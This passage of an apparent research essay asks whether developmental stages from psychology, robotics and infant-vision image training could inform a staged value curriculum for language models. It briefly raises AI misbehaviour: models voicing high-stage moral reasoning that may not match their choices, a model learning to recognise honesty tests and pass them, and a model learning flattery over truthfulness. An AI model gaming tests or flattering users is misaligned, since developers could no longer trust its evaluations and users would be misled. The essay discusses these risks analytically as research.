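In Piaget's wider theory, a child's whole way of thinking changes from one stage to the next, and many critics disputed that claim. In one of his standard tests, the experimenter shows a child two equal rows of checkers, one above the other, and then spreads one row out. Children of five or younger usually say that the longer row has more. Gelman (1978), in *Cognitive Development*, complained that such tests make young children look "remarkably inept", and argued for studying what they can do as well as what they can't. In her earlier experiments, preschoolers noticed when she secretly took a toy mouse from a row of three, but treated a change in spacing as unimportant.

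Gelman also trained five-year-olds who had failed Piaget's test. They learned to pass after getting feedback on many problems about number and length, and then solved more than half of the problems about liquid and clay, which she hadn't taught. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) reviewed this kind of work and asked whether children's thinking in Piaget's "preoperational" stage, roughly ages two to seven, is really preoperational. Piaget's defenders reply that an early, fragile success with three mice isn't the general understanding he had in mind. That is fair, but it makes the stage harder to identify, because a child's apparent stage then depends on which test the psychologist chooses.

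Robert Siegler found that even a single child thinks about the same problem in different ways. A six-year-old may add three and five by counting from one, counting up from five, remembering the answer or guessing, and may use a different method for the same sum the next day. Siegler described development as overlapping waves, in which children have several strategies at any age and change how often they use each one. This is consistent with Kohlberg's data, in which a third of the answers came from outside a person's main stage.

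Turiel, who had tested Kohlberg's theory in 1966, later became one of its main critics. He argued that children distinguish morality from convention much earlier than Kohlberg believed. Judith Smetana asked three- and four-year-olds about breaches of nursery-school rules. The children said that hitting another child would be wrong even if the school had no rule against it, but that sitting in the wrong place was wrong only where there was a rule. Children who thought that right and wrong come entirely from authority would not make this distinction. A curriculum that began with pure obedience, to imitate stage 1, would therefore be a poor copy of real children. People differ, however, in what they count as moral rather than conventional. Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues found in 1993 that many people in Brazil and the United States, especially poorer ones, judged some disgusting but harmless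 acts to be wrong even where custom permits them.

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected to what his scale measures. His first sample was all boys, and the highest stages concern rights and justice. She argued in 1982 that women more often reason from care and responsibility towards particular people, and the scale tends to place such reasoning at stage 3. The claim about women has weak support. Walker reviewed the studies in 1984 and found few differences between the sexes, though critics challenged his methods. Her objection to the scale doesn't depend on that claim, because someone still has to decide which moral outlook counts as advanced. A developer who stages a curriculum has to make the same decision.

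Haidt went further in 2001 and argued that people mostly reach a moral verdict first and find reasons for it afterward. In interviews, he and his colleagues described a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and are not harmed. Many people called it wrong, gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, and kept their verdict after running out of reasons. Royzman and colleagues later found that many interviewees didn't believe the act was harmless, so they may have had reasons after all. But if Haidt is even partly right, stages of reasoning describe how people defend a choice more than how they make it.

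Kohlberg knew that people don't always act on their moral judgments. *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education* (Kohlberg, 1971) cites a survey in which 75% of American adults said it was wrong for Heinz to steal, though most said they might do it themselves. Kohlberg still expected people at higher stages to behave more consistently and predictably, because they rely on more stable standards. For example, the settled laws that guide a person at stage 4 vary less than the feelings of others that guide a person at stage 3.

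This is the closest Kohlberg's theory comes to a claim about predictable values. Crain reports some support for it, for example in studies of cheating, but no clear-cut result. Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies in 1980 and concluded that moral reasoning and conduct are related, but he thought other variables must also be involved, such as how much a person cares about being consistent.

### Growing memory in place of general stages

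From about 1970, psychologists known as neo-Piagetians tried to keep what was right in Piaget's theory without its general stages. Juan Pascual-Leone proposed that the number of things a child can hold in mind at once grows by one every two years, from one at about age three to seven at about fifteen. On this view, a young child might judge the two boys by the broken cups alone because weighing damage against intention means keeping both in mind.

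Robbie Case thought that total capacity stays much the same but practised operations take up less of it. He and his colleagues had adults count in unfamiliar made-up words, which slowed them to about the speed of six-year-olds. The adults then remembered about as few of their results as six-year-olds do. Graeme Halford counted how many related things a person can compare at once, and put the limit at two from about age two, three from about five and four from about eleven. Kurt Fischer argued that skills grow separately in each domain and depend on support, so the same child performs at a higher level just after seeing a demonstration than when working alone. On his account, a child has a range of levels in each domain rather than a single stage.

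These theories explain why a child can be ahead in arithmetic and behind in moral reasoning. But their predictions about which problems a child can solve depend on how a theorist counts the steps or relations in each problem, and two theorists can count differently. Memory also depends on knowledge. Michelene Chi found in 1978 that child chess players remembered positions on a board better than adults who knew less about chess, although the adults remembered more digits. Because memory and skill both improve with age, a correlation between them doesn't show that one causes the other.

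Case did apply his ideas to teaching. He and Sharon Griffin designed a programme of number games, based on a mental number line, for kindergartners from poor neighbourhoods. Children who took it did better at arithmetic than those who hadn't. But the comparison children didn't get the same games in a different order, so the gain is evidence for the programme's content rather than its order. If memory growth drives development, a developer might do as well to start with a small model and enlarge it as to order its lessons.

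### From the order of development to an order of lessons

Boom and colleagues distinguish the order in which stages appear from their logical order, in which each stage improves on the last. A curriculum needs the order in which teaching works best, and neither of these establishes what that is.

Even if children normally pass through a stage, it doesn't follow that the stage should be taught. Many children learning English start by saying "went", switch to "goed" once they have picked up the rule for the past tense, and later return to "went". Hardly any child skips this mistake, but teachers don't teach it. The same reasoning applies to Kohlberg's early stages. If children do pass through a stage of pure self-interest on the way to better ones, that doesn't mean a language model should first be trained on text that praises self-interest.

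Children can also develop in sequence for reasons that have nothing to do with a curriculum. Their brains mature, adults talk to them about simple things first, and they may need one idea in order to grasp another. Only the last is a reason to stage lessons, and it is a good but limited one. Nobody can understand a conflict between two promises without knowing what a promise is, and Crain describes evidence that children advance in moral reasoning only after comparable advances in logic. But a learner who meets promises and conflicts between promises in the same week may still learn the simple idea first. Walker's experiment is some evidence for this, because the children in it moved up in order even when they heard arguments from two stages ahead.

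### Kohlberg's stages applied to language models

Researchers have scored language models on Kohlberg's scale too. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, asked 14 models to play a teacher and respond to 88 dilemmas written for the study. Nine human experts voted on the level of each answer, from 1 (preconventional) to 3 (postconventional). In English, nine models averaged between 2.5 and 2.8, and the other five scored almost exactly 2. In Chinese, those five scored 0.85 to 0.95 higher, a difference of nearly a whole level, which makes it hard to place them at any one stage.

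Oddly, though, the middle-sized model in one family scored 2.74 in English, while the smaller and larger models both scored 1.99. Quirks in how the models answered or how the experts rated them may explain part of the difference.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric*, gave six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's, to 13 models such as GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models answered each dilemma three times under each of three conditions: directly, after an instruction to reason step by step, and in the role of a moral philosopher. Language models judged the stage of every answer and placed 86% at stages 5 and 6. Kasat and colleagues put the figure for people at about 20%, with half at stage 4. Model size made little difference, and the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17.

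Kasat and colleagues suggest that alignment training, the part of post-training that rewards approved conduct, has taught models the language of mature moral thought without the development that leads to it in people. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

Some of the study's details conflict. The main results classify 10% of answers as stage 4, but the appendix shows stage 4 answers from only two of the 13 models, at about 11% each, which would be under 2% overall. The reported shares imply an average stage of 5.1, while the averages for individual models work out to 5.4 overall. Kasat and colleagues give every model a consistency score above 0.90 across dilemmas, then describe one DeepSeek model as having notably low consistency. These conflicts don't overturn the main finding, since the models' answers are mostly at stages 5 and 6 in every version of the numbers.

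The comparison with people is less reliable. The judges placed 31% of answers at a stage that Kohlberg had removed from his manual because too few people reached it. Part of the human baseline comes from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom self-driving cars should spare, which didn't measure Kohlberg's stages. The judges are language models with alignment training, and no human scored the answers as a check. The judges may have rewarded elaborate wording, as Moran and Joniak's readers did. Textbooks also print sample answers to the Heinz dilemma for each stage, so the models being tested have probably read examples of stage 5 answers.

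The study also cannot show that alignment training is the cause, because Kasat and colleagues tested no model without post-training. They offer a model tuned for programming as a partial control, which they say had less moral training and scored lower. Its moral vocabulary was sparser, but its average stage was 5.33, higher than the 5.00 of a general model of similar size from the same company. They also treat the models' consistency across dilemmas as a sign that the models are not reasoning. Kohlberg would have taken it as a sign that they are, since he expected a person at a given stage to reason the same way whether a dilemma involved a drug or a promise.

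Their most interesting claim is that some models, three especially, attached high-stage reasons to what the paper calls low-stage choices, though reasons and choices broadly matched in most models. But they classed each choice as breaking a rule or following it, and treated rule-breaking as the principled action. Kohlberg deliberately avoided ranking choices this way, because people can defend either choice at any stage. The models' choices also depended mainly on the dilemma. Nearly all of them chose to break the rule in the dilemma about stealing food and to follow it in the one about a doctor telling the truth.

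As a better test, Kasat and colleagues propose pairs of dilemmas in which the answer that sounds most principled conflicts with the right action. But the model would still only state its choice, in the same reply as its reasons. In a stricter test, the model would first state its principle, then act as an agent on a task it could complete only by breaking that principle, and researchers would record what it did.

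## Robots that start with limited bodies and senses

In developmental robotics, researchers build robots that acquire skills gradually, as infants do. The field's central idea is that early limits can make learning easier. Newborns see poorly, remember little and barely control their limbs. Turkewitz and Kenny argued in 1982 that these weaknesses help babies by reducing the information they have to deal with.

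Theories of how children's memory grows suggest introducing a learner's abilities in stages, as well as its lessons. Robots are well suited to testing this because a roboticist can erase what a robot has learned and train it again without the early limits on its body and senses, which a psychologist can't do with a child.

### Freezing and freeing joints

The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked how people coordinate a body with so many joints. He proposed that beginners hold some joints stiff, especially those far from the trunk, and release them as they improve. For instance, someone writing on a blackboard with their weaker hand tends to lock the wrist and fingers and move the whole arm.

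Freezing some of a robot's joints at first could reduce the number of combinations of joint settings it has to test. Suppose an arm has six joints with ten settings each, which gives 10⁶, or a million, combinations. An engineer could freeze four joints halfway through their range and let the robot try all 10 × 10 = 100 combinations of the other two. The engineer then frees the four joints, and the robot searches only near the best combination it has found, moving each joint by at most one setting. That adds at most 3⁶ = 729 combinations, so the whole search takes no more than 829 tests instead of a million.

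Training a robot with two joints before all six works only if a good six-joint movement is close to the best two-joint one. Otherwise, the robot learns a mediocre six-joint movement close to the two-joint one.

In *Adaptivity through alternate freeing and freezing of degrees of freedom*, Lungarella and Berthouze (2002) found a limit to this method with a small humanoid robot learning to swing. Starting with fewer joints made exploration more efficient. But when something disturbed the swinging, releasing the joints step by step was not enough, and the robot did better if it alternated between freezing and freeing them. In *Motor skill acquisition under environmental perturbations* (2004), they changed only how the robot and its surroundings affected each other, and again a single round of freezing and freeing didn't give the best performance. They suggest that a robot may need to freeze joints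 again when a disturbance pushes it out of a stable posture or the task gets harder.

A curriculum based on this finding would return to simple material whenever hard cases disrupted what the learner already knew. The sequence that Aydin and colleagues propose for honesty does not include this step.

### When to lift a limit

In *Simulating development in a real robot*, Gómez, Lungarella and colleagues measured how much time early limits can save. Their industrial robot arm had to move a coloured object from the edge of its cameras' view to the centre. In one condition, the arm began with a blurred image, one working joint, few pressure sensors and a small neural network. When it performed well enough, a program sharpened the image, freed another joint, added sensors and enlarged the network, keeping the old weights. After two upgrades, the arm had the same equipment that it had from the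 start in the other condition.

The staged arm mastered the full task after about 4,150 learning cycles, including those in its earlier stages, and the unstaged arm after about 7,480. At roughly a third of a second per cycle, that is 24 minutes compared with 44. But vision, joints and network all changed together, so it's unclear from the experiment which mattered. Gómez and colleagues also hoped to support the idea that starting small makes a robot more robust, but they measured only learning speed. Staging didn't make the learning time more consistent. The standard deviation was 149 cycles with staging and 105 without, though that difference means little with only 15 experiments.

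In *Developmental Learning for Autonomous Robots* (2007), Lee, Meng and Chao lifted a limit on their robot when its learning levelled off. *Staged Competence Learning in Developmental Robotics* (2007) summarizes this method as "Lift-Constraint, Act, Saturate". The robot, a two-jointed arm above a table, learned by mapping motor commands to the positions they produced. At first it had no sense of touch and pushed objects out of the way. By trial 100 it had found about 85% of the positions along the edge of its reach. Once discoveries levelled off, the program switched on touch, and the arm began to stop at objects and touch them repeatedly.

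Lee and colleagues also had the arm start with a coarse map and switch to finer ones at trials 34 and 68, because coarse maps fill up faster and fine ones are more accurate. They didn't test an arm that learned without stages, so they showed that the method works but not that the stages help. A learner can also stop improving while it is still performing poorly, and this rule would move it to the next stage anyway.

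Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, released the joints of an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, roughly from the head down. In one test, they compared different times for freeing the neck, at ten-minute intervals within a one-hour session. The robot learned most about moving its head when they freed the neck 10 to 20 minutes in. When the neck was free from the start, the robot couldn't learn correct head movements until it had partly learned to control its eyes, and it learned more slowly overall. When they freed the neck much later, too little of the hour remained for learning.

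So part of the sequence appeared without a schedule, because one skill depended on another. But a well-timed schedule also saved time.

Law and colleagues then tested whether early learning helps later learning. Before it could see, a simulated iCub spent ten minutes waving its arms inside a crude model of a womb and recorded the arm positions at which it touched the wall. It later used these positions as starting points for learning to reach. On average, its hand then travelled 107.5% of the straight-line distance to a target, compared with 149.5% for a robot that didn't use them. Because the second robot never used the positions, the result is stronger evidence that they helped than that learning them first did.

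In their experiments, stages made it easier to read what a robot had learned. The iCub stored its skills as explicit rules that linked a situation and an action to an outcome, such as touching an object after reaching towards it. A simulated robot that could generalize its rules but had no stages accumulated 19,244 of them while learning to touch or point at objects anywhere around it. With stages, it accumulated 227, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon. But a language model doesn't keep a list of rules, so we can't infer from this whether a linear probe would find values more easily in a staged model.

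### Bodies that grow

Some researchers change the robot's body. In *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, Bongard (2011) ran 5,000 simulated trials in which populations of robots evolved to move towards a light 20 metres away. A program tested neural networks that controlled the robots, discarded many of the poor ones and made slightly altered copies of the rest. The final robot always had four or six upright legs, but in some trials the early robots began each test with a legless, eel-like body and grew legs as they moved. Each time a population succeeded, the legs grew sooner in the next phase, until the robots had them from the start.

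Growth during the test sped up evolution for the six-legged robot in all five versions of the task. For the four-legged robot, it gave a significant advantage only in the hardest version, with the light 45 degrees to one side. Controllers evolved with growth also lost less performance when Bongard applied small random disturbances to the robots.

Bongard also tried a stricter sequence, in which robots had no legs in the first phase, then short legs, longer legs and finally full legs. Their legs did not grow during a test. These populations took longer to succeed than populations that had full legs throughout. Each new body changed the sensor signals that followed a given movement, so a controller tuned to the old body did badly in the new one. Consistent with this, schedules did well when the first phase covered every form of the body and badly when it covered only the infant form.

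In the schedules that worked, every controller had to operate the adult body for at least part of each test, starting in the first phase. In terms of training text, these schedules resemble a mixture whose proportions gradually shift, while the failed one resembles a curriculum that withholds all hard cases until the easy stage is over. Bongard suspects that the variety of bodies also explains the robustness, because a controller that has worked in many bodies has already dealt with changes in how movement affects the senses.

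Benureau and Tani (2022), in *Morphological Development at the Evolutionary Timescale*, had more success with changes between generations. Their simulated robots started with baby bodies that gradually became adult ones over a few thousand generations. These robots evolved better gaits, and different kinds of gait, than robots that had adult bodies throughout. The gradual change may explain why this worked when Bongard's abrupt steps did not. The result also suggests that staging can affect what a learner ends up doing as well as how fast it learns.

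A robot may get some of these benefits without starting with a limited body. *Morphological Wobbling Can Help Robots Learn* (2022) describes robots whose size, mass or motor strength rises and falls around the adult value during training, without progressing from simple to complex. If wobbling helps as much as growing, the benefit comes from the variety of bodies rather than their order. The cleanest test would train the same robot with legs that grow, shrink or vary at random, like the forward, backward and shuffled runs for text.

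### When growth doesn't help

Results are mixed overall. *An Experiment in Morphological Development for Learning ANN Based Controllers* (2020) describes the results in the literature as inconsistent and notes that a robot with a changing body can do worse than one with a fixed body. *Engineering Morphological Development in a Robotic Bipedal Walking Problem* likewise reports that development has helped in some cases and been irrelevant or harmful in others.

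Naya-Varela, Faina and Duro (2020), in *Some Experiments on the influence of Problem Hardness in Morphological Development*, looked for a pattern in these results. They evolved controllers for simulated robots with four, six and eight legs for 300 generations. In the staged runs, the legs grew from 10 to 17.5 centimetres and reached full length at generation 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 or 120. In the control runs, the legs were full length throughout. They ran each condition 30 times and scored controllers by how far the robot walked in three seconds.

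Growth helped the four-legged robot when it ended at generation 60 or 80, and the six-legged robot only when it ended at generation 20. It made no significant difference to the eight-legged robot at any growth rate. Naya-Varela and colleagues assume that walking is harder to learn with fewer legs, and conclude that growth helps more as the task gets harder.

This experiment controls for dose and recency better than most. All the robots trained for the same number of generations and finished with full-length legs. The four-legged robots that stopped growing at generation 60 walked farther than the controls, even though they had only 240 generations of practice with their adult bodies and the controls had 300. So extra practice with the adult body can't explain the gain.

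The statistical evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Six growth speeds and three robots make 18 comparisons. If growth had no effect, we would still expect about one significant result at the usual 5% threshold. A simple correction divides the threshold by 18, which gives 0.0028. Only the four-legged robot with growth to generation 60 passes, with a p-value of 0.0024. The six-legged result also looks fragile, because growth to generation 20 helped but growth to generation 40 did not.

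Even if all three gains are real, a developer would have to find the right speed. Naya-Varela and colleagues could try six speeds, in an experiment of 630 runs, because training a simulated robot takes little compute. Nobody can pretrain a large language model that many times to find a good schedule.

### Stages that nobody planned

Engineers usually decide which of a robot's joints to free and when. *Proximodistal Exploration in Motor Learning as an Emergent Property of Optimization* (2017) describes a model that needed no such schedule. Optimizing its movements was enough to make it freeze its joints and then free them in proximodistal order, from the trunk outwards.

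Curiosity can produce stages too. In the Playground Experiment, researchers put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. The robot could turn its head, bite and bash, but had no information about which action suited which toy. A program tracked how quickly its predictions were improving for different kinds of action, and usually chose the kind with the fastest expected improvement. This steered the robot away from things it could already predict and things it could never learn to predict.

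In one run, the robot began with random actions and then spent a while just looking around. Next it bit in every direction, whether or not a toy was there, and then bashed in the same way. It matched each action to the right toy only later, biting the one it could bite and bashing the one it could bash. Nobody had programmed this sequence or rewarded the robot for success.

The researchers then ran 200 simulated versions. Only 34% showed a full sequence, in which looking came first and clumsy versions of each action came before successful ones. Yet the robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run, and of successful bashing in 78%. The outcome for biting was therefore much more predictable than the sequence leading to it.

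In a simpler simulation, the researchers compared curiosity with random choice, which is the closest thing here to a shuffled corpus. A wheeled robot made sounds that affected a toy. Some sounds made the toy's position easy to predict, others made it hard but possible to learn, and the rest made it random. The curious robot concentrated first on the easy sounds and later on the hard ones. It learned the hard part about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

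Much of that gain could come from extra practice on the hard sounds, which were the only ones tested. Once the curious robot had moved on to those sounds, it spent 85% of its time on them, compared with a third for the random robot.

Having a learner avoid whatever it can't predict would also be risky for moral lessons. Thoughtful people often disagree about hard dilemmas, so labels from many people would often conflict. A learner that chose lessons based on its own progress might treat those dilemmas as noise and skip them.

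### From walking to values

All these researchers could measure success easily, for example by timing how long a robot took to reach a light or comparing the path of its hand with a straight line. They could also choose a sensible time to lift a limit by counting new positions or seeing when performance had improved.

Honesty is harder to measure. A model might pass every simple test of honesty because it has learned to recognize such tests. A developer who followed the levelling-off rule would then move it on to dilemmas too early.

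Early learning also serves a different purpose in a growing body than in a curriculum for values. Naya-Varela and colleagues point out that new learning usually overwrites the old as the body changes, and that adult walking isn't assembled from pieces of baby walking. The early solution only has to give the search a good starting point, whereas early lessons about values have to last. If a model learned not to deceive people and then lost that tendency while studying dilemmas, the curriculum would have failed, however quickly the model learned the dilemmas.

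Bongard's robots kept some early habits. Their final gaits still relied heavily on the spine, which was the only way the legless body could move. In one typical trial, some of the final robot's six legs didn't move. The robot still reached the light, so the habit did no harm in that case, but a harmful habit could persist in the same way.

Bongard's robustness test comes closest to measuring whether a value is stable, because it compares behaviour before and after a disturbance. But its small random disturbances are much milder than a determined jailbreak attempt or further training.

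The finding about freezing joints may apply more directly to what a model is allowed to do than to its values. The results with the swinging robot suggest that a developer who expands an agent's permissions in steps should also be ready to withdraw some when conditions change.

None of these robots learned a norm. *Morphological Development in Robotic Learning* (Naya-Varela, Faíña and Duro, 2021), a survey of robots with changing bodies, groups the research around walking, reaching, grasping and vocalization, which are all physical skills. But a robot that can already grasp could also learn rules about when not to. An iCub might first learn to leave a toy alone while a child is holding it, and then what to do if the toy is dangerous. Researchers could teach copies of the robot these lessons in either order or mixed together, with 30 simulated runs of each. They could then count how often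 each copy takes a toy from a child in situations it wasn't trained on.

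## Image recognition trained on an infant's view of the world

Developers can give an image classifier poor eyesight at first, as some roboticists did with their robots. Most of the robot experiments measured how quickly or how well a robot learned a skill. With images, researchers can also find out what a network bases its answers on, which is closer to the question about values. The clearest case is the developmental visual diet (DVD), a training schedule from a German team. The images start out blurred, faint and grey, and improve at a rate taken from measurements of human eyesight.

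### An airplane with an elephant's skin

A photograph of an elephant shows both its outline and its grey, wrinkled skin. Either is usually enough to identify the animal, so a network can do well on ordinary photographs by relying mostly on one. Researchers test which one it relies on with images in which the two conflict, such as an airplane's outline filled with elephant skin. People usually label this image an airplane, while standard networks more often label it an elephant.

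The usual measure is shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that answers "airplane" (the shape) 34 times and "elephant" (the texture) 66 times has a shape bias of 0.34. The formula ignores answers that match neither cue, so a network that gives nine shape answers, one texture answer and 90 others scores 0.90 even though it rarely identifies either cue. The DVD paper therefore also counts shape and texture answers separately.

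Networks in general still have trouble with shape. A September 2026 study led by Biyu He of New York University found that over 200 networks did worse than people at recognizing objects when only the overall shape was available (Voss, 2026, *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*). People reliably recognize a cat from a rough silhouette, for example (ntv, 2026, *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten*).

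### From newborn to 25 during training

The DVD team collected measurements of three human visual abilities from birth to 25 years, or 300 months, and fitted a smooth curve to each. During training, a program assigns the network an age in months and alters every image to match human vision at that age.

The first ability is acuity, or sharpness of vision. A newborn's acuity is about 20/600, which means the newborn must be 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees from 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the team's formula converts this acuity to a blur with a standard deviation of about 9 pixels. At normal adult acuity, the standard deviation is 0.3 pixels, which is hardly noticeable.

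For colour, the program mixes a grey copy of the image with the original. The result is (1 − S) × grey + S × original, where S rises with age from 0 in a newborn to 1 in an adult.

To mimic an infant's limited sensitivity to contrast, the program breaks each image down into wave patterns, from broad bands of light and dark to fine ripples, each with its own strength. It deletes every pattern weaker than a threshold and rebuilds the image from the rest. In the middle version of the diet, the threshold starts at one ten-thousandth of the strongest pattern's power at birth and falls towards zero as the network's simulated age increases. Unlike blur, which removes fine detail however strong it is, this filter removes faint patterns of any width. The team argues that strong, broad patterns carry an object's overall structure, and that faint ones add little beyond uniform texture.

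### How much shape bias changed

The team trained networks for 300 epochs (passes through the training images) on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million images in 565 categories. It used three versions of the diet, which increase the network's simulated age at different speeds.

| Training | Months of age per epoch | Epoch at which the network reaches 25 | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard images | none | none | 0.34 |
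| DVD-P | 4 | 75 | 0.70 |
| DVD-B | 2 | 150 | 0.83 |
| DVD-S | 1 | 300 | 0.90 |

Networks that aged more slowly had more shape bias. This seems to be because slower ageing means more training on poor images, though the versions also differ in how they set the contrast threshold. The team tuned these settings on a smaller dataset, where it found a trade-off between shape bias and accuracy, and then used them unchanged on ecoset.

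To find out which ability mattered, the team trained a network on each possible combination of the three. Contrast development alone gave a shape bias of 0.73, and acuity alone gave 0.41, only a little above the standard network. This was surprising because earlier researchers had mostly attributed shape bias to blur. The team used only one seed per combination, but the gap between 0.73 and 0.41 is probably too large to be chance.

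The earlier research on blur also had mixed results. The National Eye Institute, a US government funder of vision research, describes an experiment in which networks learned faces better from images that went from blurry to sharp, as an infant's vision does, than from images in the reverse order. In 2021, however, Jang and Tong found that networks trained from blurry to clear kept their tolerance of blur for faces but lost it for objects. An early training stage can therefore have a lasting effect on one task and almost none on a similar one.

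### Damaged images and deliberate attacks

The DVD networks were also more accurate on images damaged in ways that the diet doesn't include. The team tested DVD-B on 16 kinds of damage, including snow, static and heavy file compression, at five levels of severity. At the severe levels it was about twice as accurate as the standard network on noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on images of poor technical quality. Some of the gain on blur is expected because the network trained on blurred pictures, so the gains on snow and static are better evidence of generalization.

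Adversarial attacks change an image slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network misclassify it. Against three attacks that use the network's own weights to find such changes, DVD-B classified 40%, 32% and 39% of images correctly at the attack strengths the team highlights, compared with 17%, 13% and 11% for the standard network. These results, and those for the 16 kinds of damage, are averages over three seeds.

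The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. Networks trained this way did well against closely related attacks, but DVD-B was about twice as accurate as they were when random pixels were turned black or white. DVD training also took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training.

All these comparisons are with networks that were not trained on the diet. They show that the diet as a whole helps with damage and attacks, but the benefit could come from the degraded images themselves, regardless of their order.

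### The same images in random order

For shape bias, the team ran a control to separate the effect of the images' order from the effect of the degradation itself. It trained networks on the same degraded images with the ages shuffled, so that an image suited to a newborn might follow one suited to an adult. These networks ended up with less shape bias than those trained in age order.

With DVD-B, shape bias was already strong at a visual age of 20 months, ten epochs into training. From then on, it stayed higher than in the shuffled networks as the images grew sharper and texture became easier to use. These results are averages over three seeds per condition.

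Recency probably doesn't explain why the networks trained in order relied more on shape. They trained on their worst images first and then had a long time to forget them, while the shuffled networks kept training on bad images until later. If the most recent images mattered most, the shuffled networks should have relied more on shape. More likely, a network whose first images contain little texture has to build its early features from shape. Once those features work, it makes fewer mistakes, so learning texture as well would improve it less. A shuffled network can use texture from the first epoch.

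This is the result on the diet most relevant to a staged curriculum, because it shows that changing only the order of the material can change what a network relies on. However, it covers only one version of the diet and one kind of outcome.

A separate group tried a similar schedule on networks that learn without labels. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) changed the training images from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp during the first 30% of training, then switched to standard images. They also trained the networks throughout to treat neighbouring video frames as similar. The combination beat standard training at recognizing objects and judging depth. The standard networks weren't trained to treat neighbouring frames as similar, so the comparison doesn't show how much the staging contributed.

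Shape perception may not need staged training. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) trained general-purpose networks on the views of simulated agents moving through a world. The networks shifted from relying on colour to relying on shape, and controlled experiments traced the change to seeing the same object from many angles. If that is right, varied images could produce some of the effects that the visual diet achieves through the order of its images. Bongard suspected that variety also made his robots robust.

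### Video from babies' heads

A network's training images affect how well it recognizes objects, and what babies see changes as they grow. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes recordings from small cameras worn on infants' heads. In the first months the scenes change slowly, and faces, ceilings and other large, stable things fill much of the view. Once babies can sit, reach and crawl, the view changes faster and contains more objects.

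In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos* (NeurIPS 2023), Sheybani, Hansaria and colleagues tested whether this natural order helps a network learn. They used about 40 hours of video from each of three age groups: 2 to 4 months, 6 to 8 months and 10 to 12 months. Their main network learned by filling in the masked 90% of each short clip. One version trained on the youngest group first and the oldest last, another in reverse, and a third on mixed ages throughout. Each version had three stages of 5,000 steps each, and they ran it with three seeds.

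The researchers then tested the networks on other people's videos. One test used the network's features to classify clips of people handling everyday objects into ten actions, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Order of training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first | 14.9% | 21.3% | 21.8% |
| Mixed ages | 11.7% | 16.5% | 20.7% |
| Oldest first | 10.1% | 10.7% | 17.7% |

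An untrained network scored 10.1%, so after 10,000 steps on video from older babies, the reversed network had learned almost nothing that helped with this test. It improved only when it reached the youngest group, and its training error fell about ten times as much in that last stage as in the first two together. The youngest babies' video seems to have got learning started.

Sheybani and colleagues attribute this to how slow and simple that video is. They measured how many basic patterns of movement it takes to reconstruct short snippets with 5% error, and found that it takes 12 for the youngest group and 33 for the oldest. When they repeated the analysis on still frames, the groups looked the same, so the difference is in how the scene moves.

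Training on the youngest ages first beat mixed ages by nearly five points after the second stage but by only about one point at the end. A test on YouTube videos of 101 activities gave similar final results: 24.2% for youngest first, 22.8% for mixed ages and 20.8% for oldest first. The mixed-age network trained on its own selection of recordings rather than an exact shuffle of the same clips, and that difference could easily produce a one-point gap.

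Training length mattered too. When the researchers gave the reversed network many more steps on the youngest babies' video at the end, it recognized toys almost as well as the network trained in the natural order. With a different optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the two orders also scored about the same on that test. Order mostly affected how soon the network learned in this experiment, but in the DVD experiment the gap in shape bias was still there late in training. Language models are pretrained for a very long time, so a curriculum that only gives a model a quicker start would probably have little effect on its values.

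Researchers now have more video of this kind. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses BabyView, a collection of more than 800 hours from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. BabyView may not settle the matter, because it lacks video from the first few months of life, which produced most of the benefit that Sheybani and colleagues found.

### From a visual cue to a value

Texture and shape usually indicate the same label, and values can overlap in the same way. In most conversations, telling the truth and pleasing the user lead to the same answer, so a model could learn either tendency, and nobody would notice which one it had learned until the two led to different answers. That happens when a user asks whether their business plan is good and it isn't, just as texture and shape indicate different labels in the image of an airplane with elephant skin.

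The shuffled control makes it plausible that training order could help determine which tendency a model learns. To imitate the diet, a developer would start with text in which honesty helps predict what comes next and flattery doesn't, then gradually add ordinary text. A few lines of mathematics can filter faint patterns out of images, but filtering flattery out of a story while keeping the honesty is much harder, because both consist of what people say to each other.

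The DVD team also chose its goal, recognition by shape, in advance. It had a formula to measure this and tuned the diet on a small set of images before using it on a large one. Few people would dispute that the airplane with elephant skin is an airplane, but moral dilemmas rarely have an answer that so many people accept.

An image classifier also doesn't care whether it uses shape. Once DVD-B reached the adult stage of training, it could use texture, but its training didn't reward texture over shape. A language model in post-training may well get higher ratings for flattering people, which is a harder test of an early habit. A fairer comparison would train DVD and shuffled networks further on images in which only texture predicts the label, and count the steps before each one stops relying on shape.

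Shape bias can also be a misleading measure. The DVD team tested networks trained on pictures whose textures had been swapped, which teaches them directly to ignore texture. These networks had high shape bias but were poor at spotting a shape hidden in a natural scene, such as a guitar formed by the buildings of a medieval village. The DVD networks were much better at it. Similarly, training a model on conversations where honesty and flattery conflict could give it an excellent score on such conversations and still leave it flattering people elsewhere.

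## Easy-to-hard ordering in language model pretraining

With the visual diet, changing only the order of the images changed what a network relied on. Researchers have tried easy-to-hard ordering on language for much longer, mostly to make models learn faster or better, with weaker results.

### Starting small

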